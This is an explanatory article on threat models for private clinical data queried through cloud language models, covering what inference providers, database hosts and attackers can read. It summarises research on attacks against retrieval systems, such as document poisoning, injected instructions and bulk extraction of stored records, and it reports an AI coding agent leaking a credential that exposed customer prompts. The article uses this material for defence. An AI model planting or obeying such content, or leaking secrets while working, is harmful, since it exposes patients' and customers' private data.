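# Threat models for private data queried through cloud language models: inference providers, database hosts and outside attackers

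## How a private question travels through cloud services

A cloud language model runs on a company's servers and answers requests sent over the internet. Organisations use these models to ask questions about private documents such as medical letters, contracts and personnel files. Each question, along with the relevant parts of the documents, passes through machines belonging to several companies, and most of those machines need the text in readable form to process it. A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, what each adversary can do, and what is out of scope. Writing a good one requires knowing where the data goes.

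The inference provider is the company that runs the language model on the user's prompt. "Inference" means running a model that has already been trained. The storage provider, or database host, keeps the documents and the index for searching them. A small clinic that rents both services illustrates the whole path.

### The clinic

Suppose a clinic holds 20,000 letters about its patients, and its staff ask a cloud model 500 questions a day. One is "Which patients stopped warfarin because of bleeding?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, so it can cause bleeding, and a doctor reviewing prescriptions could well want that list.

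The reason a patient stopped a drug is hard to find because it usually sits in running text, if anyone wrote it down. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* reports many notes that never explicitly mention stopping. The doctor had written only that the drug "had no effect" or "caused diarrhea", and prescription data had to confirm that the patient had stopped taking it. Keyword search is also of limited use. *Comparison of Rule-Based Natural Language Processing and Diagnosis Code Approaches* covered 111,338 patients on anticoagulants, the class of drugs that includes warfarin. A search for bleeding terms returned 773,779 notes and reports, but a random sample of 585 patients had a bleed in only 34 of 30,757 patient-months, so most mentions of bleeding presumably do not record an actual bleed.

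Language models handle this sort of text better, which is why hospitals want them. Griot et al. deployed an assistant inside a hospital's record system to find and summarise information (*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*). The Estonian team ran its model in its own secure environment, so no patient data left it. The clinic in this example has no machines for running a model. It runs a small application on its own server and rents everything else.

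The letters contain perhaps 24 million tokens (words or pieces of words), at 300 tokens for each of 80,000 passages. Sending them all with every question would be slow and expensive, so the application sends only the passages that seem relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

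### Indexing: turning letters into numbers

Before anyone asks a question, the application indexes the letters. It cuts the 20,000 letters into 80,000 passages and sends the text of each passage to an embedding service. The service returns an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. OpenAI's smaller current embedding model returns 1,536 numbers per text by default. The smaller the distance between two embeddings, the more closely related the texts are. "Warfarin withdrawn after a gastric bleed" and "came off anticoagulants, vomiting blood" share no words, but a good embedding model puts them near each other.

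The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand with short lists. For a question q and a passage p, the usual straight-line distance is

d(q, p) = √((q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + … )

with one term for each number in the list. The documentation of pgvector, an extension that adds this kind of search to the PostgreSQL database, uses a toy table with two stored vectors, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and a query, (3, 1, 2). The distance from the query to (1, 2, 3) is √6, about 2.4. The distance to (4, 5, 6) is √33, about 5.7. The database therefore ranks (1, 2, 3) first. Real embeddings work the same way with 1,536 terms under the root.

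The application then writes each embedding into the hosted database, and most systems keep the passage it came from in the same row. The passage has to be stored somewhere because the language model needs text in its prompt.

Two companies have already handled the whole collection before anyone asks a question. The embedding service received every passage in plaintext, because it cannot compute an embedding of text that it cannot read. The database host now stores every passage and every embedding. If the customer buys both embedding and inference from one company, such as OpenAI, the inference provider has also handled every letter once.

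### What ordinary encryption covers

Encryption uses a key to turn plaintext into ciphertext, which is unreadable without a key to turn it back. Symmetric encryption uses the same key for both steps. It is fast, so it encrypts nearly all bulk data, but both sides must first have the key. Public-key methods solve that problem with a pair of related keys, one published and one secret. They let two machines that have never been in contact agree on a shared key over a line that others may be tapping, and they let a server prove its identity by signing with its secret key.

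Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, combines public-key and symmetric cryptography. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a standard reissued in July 2026 by the IETF, the internet's standards body, describes a handshake followed by a stream of records. During the handshake, the client and server agree on shared keys, and the server authenticates itself. Both sides then encrypt everything they send with symmetric keys. An attacker who controls the whole network between them cannot read the data or alter it unnoticed, but can see how long the messages are unless the sender pads them.

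An encrypted connection protects a question only between its endpoints. In many cloud services the connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers, and the question is in plaintext there. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's own cloud for AI, points out that such a machine could end up logging thousands of user requests during a troubleshooting session.

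Disk encryption protects data at rest. According to PostgreSQL's *Encryption Options*, it prevents a thief who steals the drives or the whole computer from reading the data. It does not protect against attacks on the running machine, because the operating system provides an unencrypted view of the data while the disk is mounted, as it is all day on a database server. Encrypting the database's own files helps only slightly. According to Apache's documentation for a database with that feature, data pages and keys remain unencrypted in memory, so anyone who can read the memory can take the keys and decrypt everything.

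When most cloud companies say they encrypt customer data, they mean standard encryption, which covers data at rest and in transit. Protecting data while a processor computes on it would require encryption in use. *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications* (Huang, 2023) lists several ways to attempt this, including trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor, and homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertext. The clinic uses none of these methods.

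### One question, step by step

The doctor types the warfarin question into the clinic's application. The application has to read it, and it will later have to read the passages and the answer too, since it assembles the prompt and displays the result. All of this plaintext sits on the clinic's own server. (Many clinics would buy the application as a service, and the vendor would then handle everything that the application handles.)

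The application first sends the question to the embedding service over TLS. The service decrypts it, computes 1,536 numbers from the words, and sends them back. As with the passages, the service must have the unencrypted words to compute the numbers.

Next the application sends the question's embedding to the hosted database and asks for the eight rows with the closest embeddings, which takes one line in pgvector. By default the database compares the question with every stored embedding. Here that means 80,000 comparisons of 1,536 numbers each, or about 123 million subtractions, which is little work for a modern server. An approximate index would skip most of the comparisons at the risk of missing one of the closest passages. In either case the embeddings have to be unencrypted in the server's memory, because distances between conventionally encrypted numbers would be meaningless.

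The host searches using embeddings and never receives the text of the question. The clinic could therefore encrypt the text of its passages before uploading them, as PostgreSQL advises customers to do when they cannot trust the server's administrator. The search would still work, and the host would return eight encrypted passages for the clinic to decrypt. This option seems to be neglected. Bodea and colleagues found no mention, in the papers they reviewed, of protecting the original text stored beside the vectors. Encrypting the text would not fully protect it, since attackers can reconstruct text from embeddings, a weakness that *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) sets out to address. The clinic, however, stores its passages in the usual way, without encrypting them first, so the host's server reads eight of them from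 disk in plaintext and sends them back over TLS.

Some of the eight will be irrelevant. Arzideh, of University Hospital Essen, attributes inaccurate retrieval in medicine to embedding models that were not trained on real clinical documents. A bad match matters for privacy because it also sends the model the letter of a patient who never took warfarin.

The application builds a prompt from a few lines of instruction, the doctor's question and the eight passages, perhaps 2,500 tokens in total, and sends it to the inference provider. The provider's machines decrypt the prompt and run the model on it. Apple's engineers, who had a strong commercial reason to avoid this step, write that a large model in a data centre needs unencrypted access to the request and the personal data sent with it. They conclude that ordinary end-to-end encryption, in which the service in the middle handles only ciphertext,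 is impossible here.

The model's answer might list three patients who stopped warfarin after a bleed, with their names and dates. The answer can be more sensitive than any of the passages, because it links a person, a drug and a reason that may be scattered across the letters. It also exists in plaintext on the provider's machines before it travels back to the clinic.

(The answer may well be incomplete. The doctor asked for all such patients, and eight passages cannot describe thirty of them. The clinic could fetch eighty passages instead of eight, and the obvious price is that the provider would receive ten times as much.)

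Logs are the last stop on the route and are easy to overlook. The application may record questions, the database may record queries, and the inference provider may record prompts and answers. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy and Chalapathi, 2026) lists query logs, the index and prompt assembly among the places where such systems can expose sensitive information. Bodea and colleagues add conversation histories and caches, from which a later user might retrieve an earlier user's data. Companies keep these records to find faults, to bill or to save time. The doctor would get the same answer without them, so companies could avoid keeping plaintext there. Elsewhere on the route, some step of the computation needs the plaintext, except for the text of the passages at the database host.

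### How much each company holds

An embedding of 1,536 four-byte numbers takes 6,144 bytes, so the clinic's 80,000 embeddings take about 492 MB. The text of the passages adds roughly 100 MB. An attacker could copy the entire collection, roughly 600 MB, over a 100-megabit connection in under a minute, or steal it as a single file, such as a backup.

The inference provider receives the collection gradually, through the prompts. With eight passages a question and 500 questions a day, it sees at most 4,000 different passages a day, or 5% of the collection, and in practice fewer because many questions retrieve the same passages. If every question drew its eight passages at random, the prompts would cover about 63% of the collection after twenty days and about 95% after sixty. Real questions cluster around patients who are currently ill, so the provider would see the letters that matter to the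 clinic at the time, but its coverage would grow more slowly and might never be complete.

The prompt also makes clear why the letters were retrieved. Nothing in a letter marks it as interesting among the 20,000 in the database, but in the prompt it accompanies a question about warfarin and bleeding, and the answer names the patients who fit. The database host receives less context, namely the question's embedding and the list of the eight rows that matched it.

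The table sets out the route for the clinic as described, with standard encryption switched on everywhere.

| Who handles it | Which data | In what form | What needs the plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's application | Questions, retrieved passages, answers; every letter at indexing | Plaintext | Building the prompt and showing the answer |
| Network operators in between | All traffic between the clinic and its services | Ciphertext, with message lengths visible | Nothing |
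| Embedding service | All 80,000 passages once; every question | Plaintext | Computing the embeddings |
| Database host, on disk | All passages and embeddings, about 592 MB | Ciphertext | Nothing |
| Database host, in memory | Embeddings of passages and questions; the text of the passages it returns | Plaintext | Comparing distances (embeddings only) |
| Inference provider | Every question, eight passages with each, every answer | Plaintext | Running the model |
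| Logs and caches at any of them | Whatever the operator chooses to record | Ciphertext on disk, plaintext to anyone who can open the log | No step of the answer |

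## How a threat model for these services is built

Building a threat model takes six steps: list the assets, draw the trust boundaries, name the adversaries, state what each one wants and can do, say what is out of scope, and state the guarantee. The order matters because a guarantee means little until the reader knows which adversary it covers. For example, "Our database is encrypted" states a guarantee but leaves out the other five steps.

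### Assets and boundaries

The clinic's assets are its documents (the text of the 80,000 passages and their embeddings), its questions and answers, the keys that give access to all the medical information, and its access patterns, which record which passages each question retrieved and when. Access patterns are easier to forget than the other assets, but they can reveal private information even if every passage is encrypted. For example, many requests for the same few rows after a year with few requests suggest that a patient has fallen ill, and an observer who knows whose rows they are can identify the patient.

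A trust boundary is a line where data passes from one party's control to another's. The clinic's data crosses one when it goes to the embedding service, another when it goes to the database host and a third when it goes to the inference provider. A fourth lies inside the host, between disk and memory, because disk encryption protects data only while it is on disk.

Each boundary in a threat model needs an adversary and an objective. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of language models that run on the user's own computer, pairs each adversary with its own objectives. One adversary is an ordinary program, such as a browser extension, running under the same user account as the model. The objectives are to keep prompts off the disk and to leave as little of them as possible in memory afterwards. Another adversary supplies a malformed model file, and the objective is to reject the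 file safely.

### Kinds of adversary

An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. An honest-but-curious inference provider runs the right model on the clinic's prompt, returns the real answer, and reads its own logs. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A malicious database host could leave the letter about a gastric bleed out of the search results, which would endanger the patient's health as well as their privacy.

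A covert party falls between the two. It is willing to cheat, but only if it will probably get away with it. If cheating brings a gain g, getting caught costs l, and the chance of getting caught is p, a covert party cheats when

(1 − p) · g > p · l

Suppose a provider has promised zero data retention, meaning it will not store prompts and answers after processing a request, but would profit from breaking that promise. If exposure would cost it fifty times the profit, an audit that catches one breach in fifty is just enough to deter it. Contracts and audits work on covert parties like this one, which cheat only when the gain outweighs the risk of being caught. They do much less against a malicious party with no reputation to lose, and an honest-but-curious party can learn a great deal without breaking any rule an auditor would check.

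These labels apply to people as well as companies. A company can be honest-but-curious by policy and still employ a malicious administrator, so the model needs to treat insiders separately. An insider is a person or system with authorised access inside a provider, or anyone who has taken over that access. An outside attacker is an adversary to whom no party has given operator access.

Adversaries also differ in how long they can observe a system. A snapshot adversary obtains a single copy of the system's state, such as a stolen backup, while a persistent adversary watches the system over time. A copy of the database server's memory reveals far more than a copy of its encrypted disk. Usually only a persistent adversary can see access patterns, because a single copy contains no history unless it includes the logs.

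Collusion means that two parties combine what each sees. Suppose the clinic encrypts the text of its passages before uploading them. The database host knows which rows it returned but cannot read them, and the inference provider reads eight passages but does not know their row numbers. If the two compare timestamps, they can match text to rows, for up to 4,000 passages a day. From then on the host can recognise those letters whenever a question retrieves them. A shared owner, a thief who has broken into both companies, or a court order served on both would have the same effect, even if the companies never agreed to cooperate.

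### What to leave out

Every threat model excludes something, and the exclusions matter as much as the promises. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* excludes a fully compromised host, where the attacker already controls the operating system. That is sensible for a computer on the user's own desk, but in a cloud service it would exclude the operator, who controls the host by design and is the party customers with private data have most reason to ask about.

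### The guarantee, and what it concedes

Almost no practical system hides everything, so cryptographers state a guarantee relative to a leakage function, written L. It sets out everything that the scheme may reveal. A scheme is secure against an adversary A if some efficient program S, called the simulator, satisfies

View_A(DB, q₁, …, q_T) ≈ S(L(DB, q₁, …, q_T))

The left side is A's view, which is everything A sees while it stores the database DB and serves the questions q₁ to q_T. The right side is a fake view that the simulator produces from the output of L alone. The ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two views apart with more than a negligible advantage. If such a simulator exists, A learns nothing beyond the output of L, because A could have produced an equivalent view from that output.

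Suppose a small clinic has four letters. It pads each to 2,000 bytes, encrypts it with a key kept on site, and stores the four blocks with a host. Later it fetches block 3, then block 1, then block 3 again. The leakage L is the number of letters, the padded length and the sequence of requests, here (4; 2,000; 3, 1, 3). A simulator given only L writes four blocks of 2,000 random bytes each and requests blocks 3, 1 and 3. Good ciphertext looks random to anyone without the key, so the host cannot tell the simulator's blocks and requests from the clinic's, and the scheme is secure with leakage L.

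Without padding, the blocks would be 412, 1,390, 1,805 and 960 bytes long. A simulator given only (4; 2,000; 3, 1, 3) cannot reproduce those lengths, so the proof fails. The clinic can either restore the padding or add the lengths to L. A snapshot adversary who steals the padded blocks learns only that there are 4 blocks of 2,000 bytes each, because the stolen copy does not include the requests.

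The definition puts no limit on L, so even the full-sized clinic's ordinary hosted database satisfies it if L is the whole database. A small L can also do harm. For example, a host that sees a request for block 3 on the morning a particular patient arrives by ambulance can guess whose letter it is. Researchers call this leakage abuse, and *More Than You Expect!* (2026) examines such attacks on encrypted vector search. A customer judging a proof therefore has to consider both whether it is correct and whether its L is acceptable.

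Threat models differ in their details across recent designs for private retrieval. In *PRAG* (2026), the adversary is a semi-honest cloud server, and the proof covers any two sets of documents and questions "of equal size", so it does not hide their size. *PRAG* also adds random accesses to blur the pattern of records the system reads, because the server could use that pattern to infer the hidden structure of the search index. *Spruce* (2026) has separate leakage functions for setup and for queries. The setup leakage excludes the original text lengths and which passages the index groups together. The proof is "adaptive", so it still holds if each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, as a doctor's questions do.

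In *P²RAG* (2026), two servers share the work. The proof covers an adversary that corrupts either server, but not both, and follows the protocol, so the guarantee depends on the servers not colluding. The paper also measures how much the person asking learns about the database. Beyond the retrieved results, this leakage grows as log² N for N records. For 80,000 passages, with logarithms to base 2, log² N is about 265 bits, times a constant that the notation omits. This leakage might matter to a publisher selling answers from a private archive, but not to the clinic, whose staff may read the letters anyway.

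### Whom the academic threat models have in mind

These cryptographic designs assume an untrusted server, while most of the literature on RAG security assumes an untrusted user or document. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, the adversary can send the system any prompt and see the response, but has no access to the database.

The most formal attempt to classify the adversaries comes from Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*. They sort adversaries by access and by prior knowledge. A black-box adversary can only ask questions and read answers, while a white-box adversary can inspect some or all of the internals, including the embeddings. A normal adversary knows nothing about the documents beforehand, and an informed one knows some of them. The combinations give four types:

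| | No prior knowledge | Some prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| **White-box access** | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

They then define membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular document is in the collection, as a game. A challenger flips a coin and picks a document d\* from the collection D on heads, or from outside D on tails. The adversary submits a question q. The challenger retrieves the relevant documents, generates the answer y, and gives the adversary (q, y, d\*). The adversary then guesses how the coin landed. The system has membership privacy if no efficient adversary guesses correctly with probability greater than one half plus a negligible δ. For the clinic, d\* could be a letter recording that a named patient stopped warfarin after a bleed.

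All four types of attacker receive the same three things, so an Aware Insider has no more information than an outsider typing queries, even though an Aware Insider may by definition see the embeddings. A database host could look the letter up without playing the game. The proposed defence adds random noise to the retrieval scores, but this would not protect against the host in a system like the clinic's, where the host computes those scores.

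The defence satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can change the output. Arzanipour and colleagues wrongly conclude that the adversary's success rates with and without d\* therefore differ by at most δ, which follows only if ε is zero. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the definition allows a difference of up to (e − 1)/(e + 1), or about 0.46.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the clinic's situation. It reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, then applies STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, to four deployments. STRIDE stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving evidence), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the clinic, spoofing might be a stranger using a stolen access key to ask questions in its name, and repudiation might be a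 host's employee reading rows on a server that keeps no log.

One of the four deployments is an application that calls a language model in the cloud, as the clinic's does. The analysis lists fourteen threats to it, including an insider, "someone inside the CSP [cloud service provider] or a company developer". The insider threat scores 6.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, and ranks sixth. Moia and colleagues admit that the scale gives an insider the same score whether the model runs on the company's own premises or a third party's, although more people have access at a third party's.

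The review recommends encryption at rest, access control, monitoring, logging and strong authentication against the insider. In a cloud service the provider itself would run most of these, so they can stop one rogue employee but not the company. The review's catalogue of 47 defences includes encryption in use and trusted execution environments, but neither appears in the insider's row. Its description of information disclosure covers an adversary who extracts information from the model through prompts or reverse engineering, but not a provider reading a customer's prompt.

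*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) narrowed 17,256 search results to 135 works, of which 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. It found three mismatches between them. First, 42 attacks begin by planting malicious documents in the collection, but only four defences act at that point. Second, planted text has become fluent and plausible, while many defences still look for text that seems odd. The third matters most for privacy. Thirty-one attacks aim at broad effects, such as recovering as much of an unknown collection as possible through repeated questions, but only two defences and one evaluation address such goals. A defence that hides whether one known letter is in the clinic's database may do little against someone trying to extract every letter.

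Xu and colleagues did not count how many works treat the provider as the adversary. Going by their descriptions, about eight of the 56 defences try to keep data from the machines that do the searching, and none of the 64 attacks consists of a host reading the data it stores. The closest is one in which a tampered model leaks the documents it retrieves. Their threat model more or less guarantees this result, since it covers attackers who plant content, manipulate retrieval, inject instructions or ask probing questions.

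*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogues 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 countermeasures drawn from 43 publications, 31 of them about attacks and nine about defences. It stresses two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter the system and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt. Both are meant to keep bad material out, whereas the clinic's boundaries have to keep private material in.

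The catalogue is still useful because it adapts to the deployment. A user sets six properties, and fixed rules remove, reduce or aggravate particular risks. Suppose the clinic's letters count as an internal source, and its system is text-only, runs on an internal network, remembers no conversations, takes no actions of its own and uses a cloud model. The rules then remove six of the 41 risks, leaving 35, and they reduce four and aggravate three. The three aggravated risks are confidentiality risks that renting a cloud model makes worse. They are the only place the catalogue covers the provider, and it never treats the provider as an attacker. The catalogue's five assets do not include access patterns or keys.

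Of these four works, only the one by Moia and colleagues treats provider staff as a separate adversary. This is probably because an attack paper needs a technique to demonstrate, and a provider can read a plaintext prompt without one. Research on attacks is therefore a poor guide to how much providers matter. Palanisamy and Chalapathi note that centralised systems may expose questions and retrieved text to the service provider, and some vendors now address this risk directly. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, lists the company's own operators among those who must not see plaintext.

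### A vendor's threat model: CyborgDB

Cyborg, which sells an encrypted vector database called CyborgDB, publishes a threat model that names four adversaries: one who intercepts or alters network traffic; one with full read access to the server's memory, storage and running code; an insider, such as a cloud administrator; and a "passive data analyst" who studies access patterns, ciphertexts and index structures over time. This analyst is a persistent adversary. The model also covers theft of a disk or cloud snapshot, which is an attack by a snapshot adversary. To justify its attention to the server, Cyborg cites its own June 2025 demonstration, which rebuilt 99.38% of the original documents from a database of synthetic records in under five minutes.

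The most useful part of CyborgDB's threat model is a column headed "Residual Risk". Against an attacker who reads memory, CyborgDB relies on encryption in use with short-lived keys, but Cyborg concedes that queries in progress may still suggest which parts of the index are active. Search patterns can also leak within a session, and statistical attacks remain possible on large volumes of queries. The column is a leakage function in plain words, which few customers ever get. It doesn't quite match Cyborg's *security overview*, which promises "mathematically provable protections" against the scenarios in the threat model. A proof would have to specify exactly what leaks, which the threat model doesn't do.

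Cyborg's threat model is unclear on two other points that would be worth raising with the vendor. Cyborg gives the server-side adversary read access and lists running code on the server among its capabilities, but does not make clear whether this attacker may change search results, and so whether the model covers a malicious server or only a curious one. Cyborg also assumes that all keys remain secret, yet lists the theft of keys from the server's memory as an attack surface. These are consistent only if the keys that matter are never stored where this adversary can read them.

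Cyborg's threat model excludes compromised client devices, physical access to them, valid users who misuse their permissions, social engineering, and legal orders to hand over keys. Cyborg adds that customers can reduce the last risk by supplying or holding their own keys. For the clinic, the "client" is its own application server, where the questions, passages and answers exist in plaintext. A receptionist who looks up a neighbour's letters counts as a valid user misusing their permissions. Excluding these threats is reasonable for a database vendor, since no database can prevent them.

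CyborgDB's threat model does not list the inference provider as either an adversary or an exclusion. This is reasonable because CyborgDB does not run the language model. But a clinic that bought CyborgDB would still send eight plaintext passages to another company with every question, so a sound threat model for one component can leave most of the clinic's exposure unaddressed.

### Where the three-party division strains

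A threat model that separates the inference provider, the database host and outside attackers fits a clinic that rents inference and database hosting from two unrelated companies, but other arrangements less well.

One company may run both the model and the database. The two parties then collude by default, because they share an owner and a legal identity, and a single court order or policy change reaches the data on both sides. Separating the model from the database still helps inside the company, because they usually run on different machines with different staff, logs and retention periods. An engineer who can read the model's logs may have no access to the database, and a break-in may reach only one of them. The threat model should therefore have one row for the company as a whole, which sees everything, and separate rows for insiders on each side.

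The clinic may sign a contract with a gateway that resells a model run by another company. The clinic's encrypted connection normally ends at the gateway, which reads the prompt in order to pass it on, so both companies hold every question and its passages in plaintext. Strictly, only the model's operator is the inference provider, but the gateway needs its own row with nearly the same entries. A promise of zero data retention protects the clinic only if both companies make it. The gateway may hide the clinic's name from the model's operator, but that helps little when the letters name the clinic.

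An outside attacker who steals an operator's credentials gains an insider's powers. Moia and colleagues sensibly cover insiders and people with stolen credentials under one threat, the manipulation of private data stored in the cloud. Once the thief is in, the same protections work or fail against both. Prevention and detection differ, however. Strong authentication can keep out a thief but doesn't stop employees from using their own accounts. A login from an unusual place or at an unusual hour may expose a thief, but it won't help detect an employee who misuses access during normal work.

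The same analysis applies to all three cases if the rows describe access rather than job titles or company names. Anyone who can read a given machine's memory belongs in the row for that machine, however they gained that access.

### The clinic's grid

The clinic can set out its threat model as a grid, with a row for each adversary and a column for each asset. If it buys embeddings and answers from the same company, the embedding service belongs in the inference provider's row. The clinic can fill in the database host's row by tracing the route a question takes.

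| Adversary | Documents | Questions | Answers | Access patterns | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | | | | | |
| **Database host** | **All text and embeddings; readable on the running server** | **Embeddings only** | **None** | **All: eight rows for each of 500 questions a day** | **Disk key, in use on its server** |
| Outside attacker | | | | | |
| Insider at the inference provider | | | | | |
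| Insider at the database host | | | | | |
| Both providers in collusion | | | | | |

Each entry in the grid depends on modeling choices that should be stated beside it. Here the host is honest-but-curious and persistent, and its goal is to learn about patients. Tampering with search results is out of scope, and collusion has its own row. The documents cell covers the whole collection, not only the passages that questions retrieve, because the host can open any file on its own running server. An entry of "embeddings only" can still reveal the text, since attackers can often rebuild text from embeddings.

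Against this adversary, the clinic can therefore guarantee only that the host does not receive the answers or the wording of the questions. If the clinic encrypted its passages before uploading them and kept the key, the documents cell would list only embeddings, ciphertext and text lengths, and the host could no longer use its disk key to read the text. The cells for questions and access patterns would not change.

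## What the inference provider can read and keep

The inference provider is the only outside company that receives the clinic's questions, passages and answers together in plaintext. The way a language model works determines what the provider's machines have to read, and no contract can change that. What they keep afterwards depends on contracts, engineering habits and the honesty of every company along the route. Customers mostly have to trust the companies about what they keep, although a test published in November 2026 revealed some of it.

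### Why the model needs the words

When the warfarin prompt arrives, the provider's server decrypts it and splits the text into tokens. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, looks up a list of values for that number, and multiplies the lists by the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, about 200 times for an answer of 200 tokens. If the prompt stayed conventionally encrypted, the server could still do the multiplications, but the answer would be gibberish because the input would be random-looking bytes instead of vocabulary numbers.

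The vocabulary numbers hide nothing, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn them back into words. The intermediate results are revealing too. While the server writes the answer, it keeps a set of values for every token it has read, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again in each round. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, needs 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each of its 80 layers. For the clinic's prompt of 2,500 tokens, that makes

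2,500 × 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 819 MB

from about 10 KB of text. Anyone who has the same model can in principle recover the text from these numbers, by trying tokens one at a time and comparing the results.

The inference provider's row in the clinic's grid therefore looks like this, if the clinic buys embeddings and answers from the same company:

| Adversary | Documents | Questions | Answers | Access patterns | Keys |
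|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference provider** | **All 80,000 passages once, at indexing; up to 4,000 a day again in prompts** | **All, in plaintext** | **All, in plaintext** | **Which passages went with each question, and when, but not their row numbers** | **The clinic's access key for the model; none for the database** |

The row describes what an honest-but-curious provider could learn if it kept everything. How much it does keep is a separate matter.

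### Where copies arise

The encrypted connection ends at the provider's load balancer. Even if the provider records nothing there, an intruder on that machine can copy every request that arrives, including those the service later refuses.

The simplest request log behind the load balancer records the whole request, and old logs tend to pile up in cheap storage that nobody checks. In October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the news site Cybernews found an exposed storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Cybernews could not confirm that anyone malicious had found it first.

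Providers also run software to detect misuse, such as attempts to write malware, and keep prompts for a while so that staff can investigate patterns across several requests. Medical text could easily trigger these filters, because letters about overdoses, self-harm or a child's unexplained injuries contain many of the words a filter might look for. Staff are more likely to read a flagged letter than an unflagged one.

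Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can include sensitive personal information. The clinic would use an API (an interface for programs) under a different contract from a ChatGPT user's, so the report is weak evidence about what would happen to the clinic's prompts. It does show that a large provider has the staff and tools to read prompts in bulk.

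Two kinds of copy exist to save money. A provider may keep the key-value cache for minutes or hours, so that the next prompt that begins with the same text costs less to process. Reusing the cache is also faster, and outsiders can sometimes exploit the difference in speed. Many providers also sell cheaper processing for large jobs that can wait, for which the customer uploads a file of requests and collects a file of results. If the clinic indexed its letters this way, the text of all 80,000 passages would sit in one file of about 100 MB on the provider's storage until somebody deleted it.

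The last kind of copy goes into training or testing. Together AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers, had such a collection stolen. Its *Security event* (2026) told customers that the incident involved some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of requests, with authorisation, during routine software testing and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then published a credential for that repository while working on a public project, and an intruder used it to download the samples. They came from requests to three models, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. The intruder took the prompts from this testing copy, without breaking into the servers that ran the models.

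### What zero data retention promises

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes zero data retention (ZDR) as a promise not to store prompts and answers "routinely" after processing a request. The word "routinely", which the strict form of the promise omits, leaves room for most of the exceptions.

The value of the promise depends on how long an intruder stays. Suppose an intruder enters the provider's systems on day a and leaves on day b, and the provider keeps prompts for r days. The intruder can read the stored prompts from before the break-in and every new prompt that arrives during it. At 500 questions a day, the number of the clinic's prompts that the intruder obtains is

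500 × (b − a + r)

The table compares a 30-day log with zero data retention (ZDR). The percentages are the share of the clinic's collection that the stolen prompts would contain if the eight passages for each question were chosen at random.

| Length of the intrusion | Provider keeps prompts for 30 days | ZDR, fully honoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15,500 prompts, 79% of passages | 500 prompts, 5% of passages |
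| 18 days | 24,000 prompts, 91% of passages | 9,000 prompts, 59% of passages |

Zero data retention (ZDR) protects well against a snapshot adversary or a short break-in. It leaves little for a court to demand, unless the court orders the provider to start keeping records. It helps much less against an intruder who stays for weeks, because prompts still pass through the provider's systems in plaintext. ZDR usually doesn't cover billing records, so the provider still knows when the clinic sent a prompt and how long it was.

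The written exceptions to ZDR matter as much as its definition. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI's API documentation described abuse-monitoring logs that could hold prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default. ZDR kept a customer's content out of those logs, but it required OpenAI's approval and did not cover batch jobs. Even under ZDR, OpenAI kept images that looked like child sexual abuse material for human review. Anthropic also offered ZDR by agreement and excluded batch jobs. It kept the results of its safety classifiers and reserved the right to keep a flagged customer's prompts and answers for up to two years. Google's Vertex AI cached prompts and answers in memory for up to 24 hours unless the customer switched this off. Customers had to obtain a separate exemption from abuse logging, and Google still stored prompts for 30 days when a request used Google Search to support its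 answer.

Companies revise these pages often, so the clinic should go by the text attached to its own contract. It would need to ask in particular about the exceptions for abuse filtering and batch jobs. The letters most likely to trigger an abuse filter are among the most sensitive, and the cheap batch job the clinic might use to index all its letters would probably fall outside ZDR.

Some public bodies restrict what their staff can enter instead of relying on the provider's promise. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told government staff in July 2026 not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms. Taiwan's Executive Yuan has barred its staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI since 2023, but allows closed models on its own premises, depending on how secret the material is.

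### Several companies behind one address

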